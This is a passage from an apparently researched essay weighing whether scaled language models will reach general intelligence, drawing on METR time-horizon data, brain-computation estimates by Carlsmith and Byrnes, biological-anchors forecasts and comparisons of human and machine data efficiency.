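H is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the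 new figures fell within the old margins of error.

By May 2026, the models could complete tasks too long for METR's test to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the evaluation to include much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information, Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach tasks lasting a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, which helps explain why some supporters of scaling expect general intelligence soon.

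That projection is only as reliable as the tasks it is based on. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have results that a program can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic, and the sample of human testers too small and biased, to show whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The November update also tested judgment, and models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

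Records of real work provide another check on METR's estimates. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of OpenAI figures, reports that the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. With a horizon of 40 hours and β set to 1, METR's formula would predict about 93% for a three-hour task and 87% for a six-hour one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, also uses company data to argue that projections from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

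Part of this gap may come from how people estimate task times. METR hires contractors who don't know the project and work more slowly than experienced staff, so a three-hour task at OpenAI could count as a much longer one at METR. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Scaled models seem to be improving quickly at real research while remaining much weaker at it than their test results suggest.

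### Whether language models work like brains

Aeroplanes do not need to resemble birds, but if training on text made networks work like brains, that would suggest scaling was leading towards human intelligence. Some brain recordings seem to show that training has this effect. Researchers record a person's brain activity while the person reads or listens to a text, and give the same text to a language model. They then fit a simple readout, like the one in reservoir computing, to predict the brain's response from the model's internal activity. They test the readout on text they did not use to fit it.

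Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared how well 43 language models predicted brain activity. On some recordings, the best models predicted nearly all of the activity that could be predicted given the noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine patients listening to a podcast and found signals related to the next word before the speaker said it. They concluded that brains and language models share some computational principles, including prediction.

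However, two systems that process the same sentences could have related activity without computing in the same way, for example because both respond to sentence length or word meaning. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested this on the recordings Schrimpf's team used. The earlier tests had put neighbouring parts of the recordings into both the data for choosing the weights and the data for testing them. Brain activity changes slowly, so with that split a simple measure of closeness in time predicted it better than the language model did. With a stricter split, sentence length, position in the passage and fixed representations of word meaning explained most of the remaining match in one widely used set of recordings, and the model's use of context added only a little.

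In a more demanding test, Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a language model to predict which new sentences would raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. The predictions held in people whose recordings they had not used to build the model. The match is therefore useful beyond the original data, but it still concerns which features of a sentence matter. The case for shared computation would be stronger if the model went through the same intermediate steps as a brain, or failed in the same way after similar damage. So far, the evidence supports shared information about language much better than shared computation, and there is almost no evidence here about whether models and brains learn in the same way.

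### Learning on the job

Sutton himself is now one of the best-known critics of language models. He argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they were a dead end. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel summarizes Sutton's objection that language models cannot learn on the job, so however large they become, AI will need a new architecture that can. A machine with that architecture would not need a separate training phase.

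Sutton's criticism fits his earlier essay better than it first appears. Like Byrnes, he objects that language models imitate people; he wants machines to make their own discoveries. Supporters of scaling can reply that nobody programs a model's knowledge by hand, and that learning from text is a general method that improves with more computation. Both sides can therefore appeal to the bitter lesson, but they disagree about whether other people's accounts of the world can replace experience of it.

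Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He wants to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites the parameters that older skills depend on. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backprop algorithm, which keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network always has fresh ones.

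The published evidence mainly concerns the ability to keep learning new tasks, which is a separate requirement from keeping old skills. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row and found that ordinary ones gradually lost this ability. Continual backprop prevented the loss, but the networks were tiny compared with a language model.

Proponents of scaling reply that a model can learn without changing its parameters, by keeping notes and rereading them. The best recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra learned the rules of each game as it played and recorded them in a shorthand it invented. But the games are short and have simple rules. A person who has spent a year in a job knows many things she could not write down, and a model that relies on notes would lack that kind of knowledge. If that proves too limiting, developers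 would have to keep updating the parameters after release, and the model's forgetting of earlier learning would become a practical problem.

### Errors and reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, considers unreliability the main weakness of language models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that METR's best-known chart requires success only half the time. Few employers would accept a worker who unpredictably failed half of all week-long projects. Requiring greater reliability sharply shortens the tasks a model can handle. Under METR's formula with β set to 1, a model that succeeds 50% of the time on 40-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on 24-minute tasks.

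LeCun has given a more general reason to expect failures. A language model writes one token at a time, and if each token has a chance e of sending the answer off course, the chance that n tokens all stay on course is

$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, the chance that its output contains no errors is 37% after 1,000 tokens and below 1% after 5,000. This calculation assumes that the model never recovers from an error. In practice, models often correct their mistakes or run a program to check their work. They now solve problems that require far more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

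METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest that accumulated random errors are not the main problem. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, METR's usual six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The model seems to lack some abilities altogether, while others are already dependable. OpenAI's records show a similar pattern, with success on 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run and 25% of those involving writing code to run and serve models.

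Supporters of scaling answer Marcus by pointing out that METR's 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate as its 50% horizons. If the trend continues, models will eventually perform a given task dependably, though later than they first manage it. The newest models give mixed evidence. The Next Web reported that Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, down from 92% for the model it replaced. But more computation has improved problem-solving faster than judgment. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

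Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run code or verify an answer, and sees this as support for combining neural networks with explicit rules. His explanation fits software tasks better than it fits ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol with the same minimal harness, so the model itself must have improved.

### Physical skill

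LeCun's main objection is that text leaves out most of what an animal learns by watching and moving. He wants machines to learn from video by predicting an abstract representation of what will happen next, rather than every pixel, and to use those predictions to plan. In 2025 his team at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

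This supports LeCun's view that video teaches something useful about the physical world. But V-JEPA 2 is a large neural network trained by backpropagation on a vast amount of data, so it is hardly an argument against scaling deep learning. LeCun disagrees with the developers of language models about what a network should learn from and predict, but he does not think it has to copy biological neurons.

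Supporters of scaling language models can reply that general intelligence, as defined here, does not require physical skill. They also expect the same approach to work for robots once there is enough data. The company Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on robot recordings and on images and text from the internet. In 2025, robots controlled by π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. They did not always succeed, and people can do far more by hand than tidy rooms. The case for scaling depends more on future results in robotics than in any other area.

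### Whether scaled models could find what they lack

Even if deep learning in its present form is not enough, scaled models might help researchers discover the missing method. A result in mathematics gives some reason to take this seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Byrnes compared the search for the brain's learning algorithm to this same problem. If mathematicians confirm the proof, the fact that people have long failed to find an idea will no longer be much evidence that AI could not help find it soon.

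Finding a learning algorithm may be harder in one respect, because no program can quickly check whether a new idea will lead to general intelligence. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

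OpenAI's staff say people still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers working on the models' initial training developed ideas with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all sure this would last.

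## How much computation a human brain performs

Whether machines need more computing power to match people depends partly on how much computation a brain performs. If a brain does far more arithmetic than any computer, a shortage of hardware might explain why machines still lack general intelligence. If it does about as much or less, the explanation would have to be the learning method, the design or the data.

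No instrument can measure a brain's FLOP/s, because neurons do not add and multiply decimal numbers. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked instead how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task a brain can do. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to span the river, though a better design might need far fewer. He consulted more than 30 experts and warns that the way he found them may have favoured people who give low estimates.

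### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes four methods and gives most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms. He assumes that a process inside a cell affects performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. Most of the work is then to calculate what each spike does when it reaches a synapse:

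$$F = N \times r \times c$$

F is the total computation in FLOP/s, N is the number of synapses, r is the average number of spikes reaching each synapse per second, and c is the number of operations needed to compute the effect of one spike. The low and high columns below use Carlsmith's figures, and the middle column uses values roughly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

| | Low | Middle | High |
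|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

One operation is enough to add a synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total. The higher figure of 100 covers more complicated effects. Counting by neuron gives the same range. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to determine whether each of roughly 10¹¹ neurons fires. The upper figure would be enough for a model that calculates the flow of charge through the cell's channels.

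This sum leaves out learning and the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells. Carlsmith thinks these would add little, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. This is less certain for learning. If a computer had to update even one hidden quantity at every synapse each millisecond, that alone would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second.

Other considerations lower the estimate. Neurons are noisy, and many may carry nearly the same signal, so a program might be able to model groups instead of single cells. Evolution also could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the probability that the task needs more than 10²¹ below 10%.

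### Comparisons with algorithms, energy and communication

Carlsmith's second method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up the computation required to the whole brain. One candidate is the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

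Another estimate compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network. The network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second, the rate at which people can recognise them. Carlsmith supposes that matching human vision fully would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that recognising images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up", and the other values he tries give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

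The third method starts from physics. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy:

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erased one bit, the brain could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The multiplier circuits in today's chips erase far more bits per operation, so with them the same 20 watts would allow about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

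This limit is less strict than it looks, because in theory a computer can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits. Most experts Carlsmith asked still thought the brain needs far less computation than the limit allows. One reason is that much of the brain's energy goes into moving signals rather than calculating. An axon, for example, runs ion pumps along its whole length to carry a spike from one place to another.

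The fourth method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, uses the brain's communication to estimate its computation. AI Impacts treats each spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimates that a brain makes about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ such steps per second. Large computers that can follow links at that rate typically perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains balance communication and calculation as supercomputers do. Paul Christiano reached a much lower figure. He compared the brain's communication with that of a V100, a $10,000 graphics chip from before 2020 that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and judged the brain to be no better than the chip.

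The four methods share many assumptions about neurons and synapses, so their partial agreement around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measurements would be. Still, the estimates make it hard to argue that hardware is the main obstacle to general intelligence. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range, but nobody had software that would make it think.

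### Why emulation costs more

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for brain emulation, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, gives much larger figures. They estimated what a computer would need to simulate a human brain in real time at increasing levels of detail.

| What the computer simulates | Quantities to update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
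| Single spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity in small pieces of each neuron | 10¹⁶ variables | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Chemistry inside the cells | 10¹⁸ variables | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |

The figure for spiking neurons seems to be wrong, because the factors multiply to 10¹⁹ at the ten operations per update that Sandberg and Bostrom allow. Their list continues to the random behaviour of single molecules, at 10⁴³ FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts, participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered the levels at 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s the most plausible for an emulation.

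Part of the gap between these numbers and Carlsmith's comes from how often operations are counted. A simulation that updates every synapse 1,000 times a second uses nearly all its computation on synapses where nothing is happening, since a spike arrives at each one only once every one to ten seconds. Carlsmith counts operations only when a spike arrives. The rest of the gap comes from detail that an emulation includes because nobody knows which parts matter. Someone who understood the brain's algorithm could leave out the chemistry that only keeps a neuron alive, and might not need to simulate separate neurons at all.

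Copying a machine without such understanding can take a lot of computing power. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, rough imitations could run recognisable versions of its games on 25-megahertz computers. In 2011, a programmer trying to reproduce the console exactly struggled to do so in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer.

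### How complicated one neuron is

Carlsmith's estimate would be too low if a single neuron did far more than add up its inputs. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found in 2003 that a network needed at least two layers to predict the firing rate of a single pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. A later study used a harder test, which was to predict the timing of each spike.

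David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to reproduce, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal neuron receiving streams of input spikes. This took a network of five to eight layers, but one hidden layer was enough when they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. These receptors open fully only when the surrounding membrane is already excited, so neighbouring synapses that are active together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They published the study in 2021, and it forms a chapter of Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

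The finding suggests that a neuron can recognise patterns in its inputs by their timing and their place on the dendrites. It does not show that a neuron contains the equivalent of millions of useful parameters. The convolutional network that Beniaguev used had about 10 million, but it had no memory and had to reread a long stretch of past input at every step. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) tried networks with an internal state that fades over time, as a neuron's voltage does. These networks matched the same simulated neuron to the same standard of accuracy with far fewer parameters.

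The table converts those parameter counts into an estimate for a whole brain, assuming 10¹¹ neurons and two operations per parameter every millisecond.

| Network imitating the neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network of 2021 | about 10 million | 2 × 10²¹ |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Spieler and colleagues' basic model | 53,000 | 10¹⁹ |
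| Their version with dendritic branches | 8,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The first row matches Carlsmith's remark that Beniaguev's model could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The last row is more than a thousand times lower, although both rows model the same neuron. A better network removed most of the apparent complexity, and a still better one might remove more. The estimate also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Only about 20 billion of the brain's neurons are in the neocortex, and counting those alone lowers the last row to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

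Some complexity remains after these corrections. Spieler and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they simplified how their model combined its inputs, and that it needed 10 to 20 internal memory variables, many more than standard simple neuron models have. Human neurons may also be more complicated than those of rodents. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Guy Eyal and colleagues calculated that a type of human pyramidal neuron can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 for its rat counterpart. All of these results come from simulated cells. Nobody has shown that thinking depends on reproducing each neuron's spikes to the millisecond, and if it doesn't, even the lowest estimate in the table is too high.

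### Could a gaming computer run a human-level AI?

Byrnes goes further than Carlsmith. He estimates a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate applies about three years after people learn how to build such an AI, when they have had time to make it efficient.

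Byrnes estimates computation using the formula above with lower inputs: 10¹⁴ synapses, at most one spike per second and one operation per spike. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He also thinks that a program written for silicon might need about 100 times less computation than one that copies neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing so. At the time, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, thousands of times higher, although those forecasts were for a less demanding kind of AI.

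A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes estimated that an adult stores at most 100 billion bits of learned information, or about 10 gigabytes. He started from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which can probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes and contains perhaps 100 times as much information about things like vocabulary and celebrities as any person knows. By this reasoning, a person's knowledge of this kind takes up roughly one gigabyte. It occupies about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate roughly the same amount.

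In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew the 10-gigabyte figure after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. Their text alone might take 3 gigabytes or more. Byrnes now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes, or about a trillion bits, but he kept his 75% figure. The change matters more than he acknowledges. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would not fit on it. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, enough to go through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Hardware with more memory but the same bandwidth could go through 100 gigabytes only ten times a second. Byrnes could reply that most memories are inactive at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a hint to recall something, and that a program could fetch them from slower storage when needed.

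One commenter on his post objected that the card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Neurons connect to few of their neighbours, so a table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros, and multiplying it would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The commenter also argued that reading every synapse's strength as often as the brain uses it would require the bandwidth of about 100 such cards. Compressing the information would not help, because compressed data usually takes more arithmetic to read. Another commenter counted 68 trillion connections. Storing them at one byte each would take 68 terabytes, the memory of 850 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes apiece.

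Byrnes replies that a program need not store one number per synapse. A single fact may take part in 1,000 calculations, and since a synapse both stores and calculates, the brain may need 1,000 synapses where a computer needs one stored value. This is plausible, but it depends on an algorithm nobody has written. He also conceded in 2024 that a learner benefits from much more capacity than its finished knowledge requires, because it must track many ideas that will turn out to be wrong. He expects a real general intelligence to keep learning while it works, so the extra capacity would be useful after training too, though he thinks it would matter less than 1% of the time.

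### Training cost and control through chips

Raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, that training would take several hundred million times as much computation as running the trained model for a year.

If machines could learn as people do, training them would also take little computation. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eight-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. One RTX 4090 would need 24 years to do that much computation. About 630 of them could do it in two weeks if the work were divided with no loss of efficiency, but real programs always lose some.

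Governments can restrict AI by controlling chips only if dangerous AI needs many of them. Inspectors can find a data centre with thousands of advanced chips because it is expensive, uses a lot of electricity and depends on a few suppliers. Gaming computers are everywhere, and Byrnes cites a figure of 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards sold by early 2023, within months of the card's release. He thinks that if one card were enough for human-level AI, only surveillance on a totalitarian scale could keep the technology out of careless hands.

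Expensive training would not fully solve this problem, because somebody could leak or steal a finished model's parameters, and adapting a model takes far less computation than training one. Byrnes doubts that the owners of large data centres would use their AI to protect everyone else, though some people take comfort that these owners would still have smarter AI, or more of it, than anyone with a gaming computer. He points out that capable institutions have not stopped risky research on viruses, and that a single AI able to design a pandemic would be dangerous even if better ones existed.

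Byrnes's argument is about an efficient, mature version of a method that nobody has found, so it gives little reason to abandon chip controls on today's language models, which take vast numbers of chips to train. Controls might also delay a new method in its first years, if its inventors began with an inefficient version. If Byrnes's numbers are even roughly right, controls would be a poor permanent defence.

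### Biological anchors

Carlsmith wrote his report partly to supply numbers for his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used them in 2020 to forecast when general intelligence would become affordable. She compared the computation that developers could buy each year with several "biological anchors", estimates from biology of how much computation it might take to train a generally intelligent system. She averaged the anchors, giving more weight to the ones she found more plausible.

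The lowest anchor is the computation in one human lifetime. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 30 years of brain activity comes to

$$10^{15} \times 30 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

where 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor adds up the computation of all animals since the first ones with neurons, as *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* explains. Tiny worms account for nearly all of it because there have been so many of them.

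Between these extremes, Cotra imagined training an artificial network that ran at about the brain's rate:

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

The computation needed to train a network can be estimated as the product of the network's rate in FLOP/s, the number of examples it needs, and the horizon, which is how many seconds of activity it takes to find out whether a change to the network helped. A network that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ examples would require 10²⁸ FLOP to train if feedback takes one second, and 3,600 times as much if it takes an hour. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years, and her estimates varied by many orders of magnitude as a result.

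### What the overshoot shows

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the lifetime figure, and training Grok 4 about 500 times as much. Neither model could learn an unfamiliar job the way a 30-year-old can. A lifetime's worth of computation is therefore not enough to produce that ability with the methods developers have used.

This conclusion depends only partly on the choice of 10¹⁵. Spread over 30 years, the computation for GPT-4 equals a rate of 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and that for Grok 4 equals 5 × 10¹⁷. Grok 4 therefore used more than 30 years of brain computation at every value in Carlsmith's main range. But if matching a brain takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more, no model in these estimates has had as much computation as a person.

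Everyone else needs another explanation for the overshoot. Evolution gave the brain a useful design before birth, whereas a language model starts from random parameters. Some of a model's training also goes into learning far more facts than any person knows. And the brain may have a better learning method, since it needs much less data. The total in FLOP doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and only the last gives much support to people who want to copy how the brain learns.

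Cotra expected the algorithms of 2020 to need more than a lifetime of computation, because she estimated that they were about 300 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Multiplying the lifetime figure by 300 gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 also exceeded, though the upper end of her range would be 3 × 10²⁷. David Schneider-Joseph criticised the 300-fold estimate in a comment that Scott Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argued that these would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they provide hardly any information about how good learning algorithms were in 2020.

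### Why Cotra's forecast was probably too late

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the model's median date forward from 2053 to 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviews what went wrong, using John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model.

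Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending on AI and the price of computation fairly well, but they greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mainly on a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance at recognising images had halved every 16 months. She assumed even slower progress for general intelligence, with algorithms becoming about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's data suggested that they had become three times as efficient each year. Together with growth in computation, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth the forecasts had assumed.

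Over five years, a difference of that size compounds to a factor of about 230. Gaining twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for general intelligence moved to 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had rejected the whole approach in 2021. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected someone to invent a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as people learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had decades to find a better one, so the true date was probably earlier.

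Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date but, so far, wrong about the reason. No new method has replaced deep learning, and progress has been smooth enough to measure in effective computation, as Cotra assumed. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained that her elaborate model depended on one or two uncertain inputs. He focused mainly on the falling price of chips and mentioned algorithms only briefly, but algorithms turned out to be the input that mattered.

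These reviews test Cotra's growth rates but not her anchors, because nobody can know how much computation it takes to train a general intelligence until someone has trained one. Alexander considers this a small problem, and the arithmetic partly supports him. If the true requirement were 1,000 times higher than expected, growth of 10.7-fold a year would make up the difference in about three years. But this assumes that growth stays that fast and that more computation is enough with methods like today's. Yudkowsky disputed the second assumption. If a machine needs a learning method that nobody has thought of, estimates of computation cannot predict when someone will discover it.

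## Whether people learn from less data than machines, and why

The main reason to think the brain has a better learning method is how little data people seem to need. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by age 12. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, 250,000 times as many. The figure for children is probably too high. Recordings of children under four suggest they hear a few million words a year from adults, which would come to tens of millions by age 12.

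Other skills show similar gaps. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, imitated about 18 years' worth of human games and then played another 13,300 years' worth against itself, according to an estimate in a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. A person can become competitive in less than a year. Teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours, whereas Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles on public roads.

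None of these comparisons is quite fair, because the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how objects and people move, and the child sees and touches many of the things that words describe. The size of the gap depends on what counts as data.

### Whether to count what a child sees

LeCun has argued that a child takes in far more data than a language model. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second each and 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1.15 petabytes by age four, or 57 times as much as 10 trillion tokens of text. The LessWrong essay gives a lower figure, based on measurements of guinea pig retinas that suggest only about 10 bits per second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's rate. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister gave a much higher estimate in 2024, of about 10⁹ bits per second for the human senses.

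The table multiplies these rates by the 2 × 10⁸ seconds that a child is awake before age 12. It compares the totals with the information in 40 trillion tokens, about the largest published training set the essay lists, at four bits per token.

| What one counts up to age 12 | Bits | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard, about 100 million | 5 × 10⁸ | 1/300,000 |
| Vision, at the guinea pig rate | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 times as much |
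| Vision, at LeCun's rate | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 200 times as much |
| All senses, at 10⁹ bits per second | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1,250 times as much |

If vision counts, the child has more data than the model. But the number of bits is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what she saw a moment earlier.

People who cannot see provide a better test of whether human intelligence depends on the sheer quantity of sensory data. Byrnes estimates, without having checked the numbers closely, that vision supplies more than 99% of that data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. If intelligence depended on quantity, losing that much should do enormous damage. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as everyone else except at tasks that require the missing sense. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar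 argument about reasoning, although it says that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks.

This is good evidence against counting raw visual data, but it does not show that only words matter. Even at the guinea pig rate, the remaining 0.5% comes to about 10¹³ bits by age 12, some 20,000 times the information in the words. Touch and movement may teach a deafblind child much of what others learn about objects by looking. Byrnes also points out that a fair comparison would include the images developers use to train their models.

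### Language models with a child's share of words

One way to avoid this accounting problem is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, limits teams to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The third edition also limited models to about ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 32 models.

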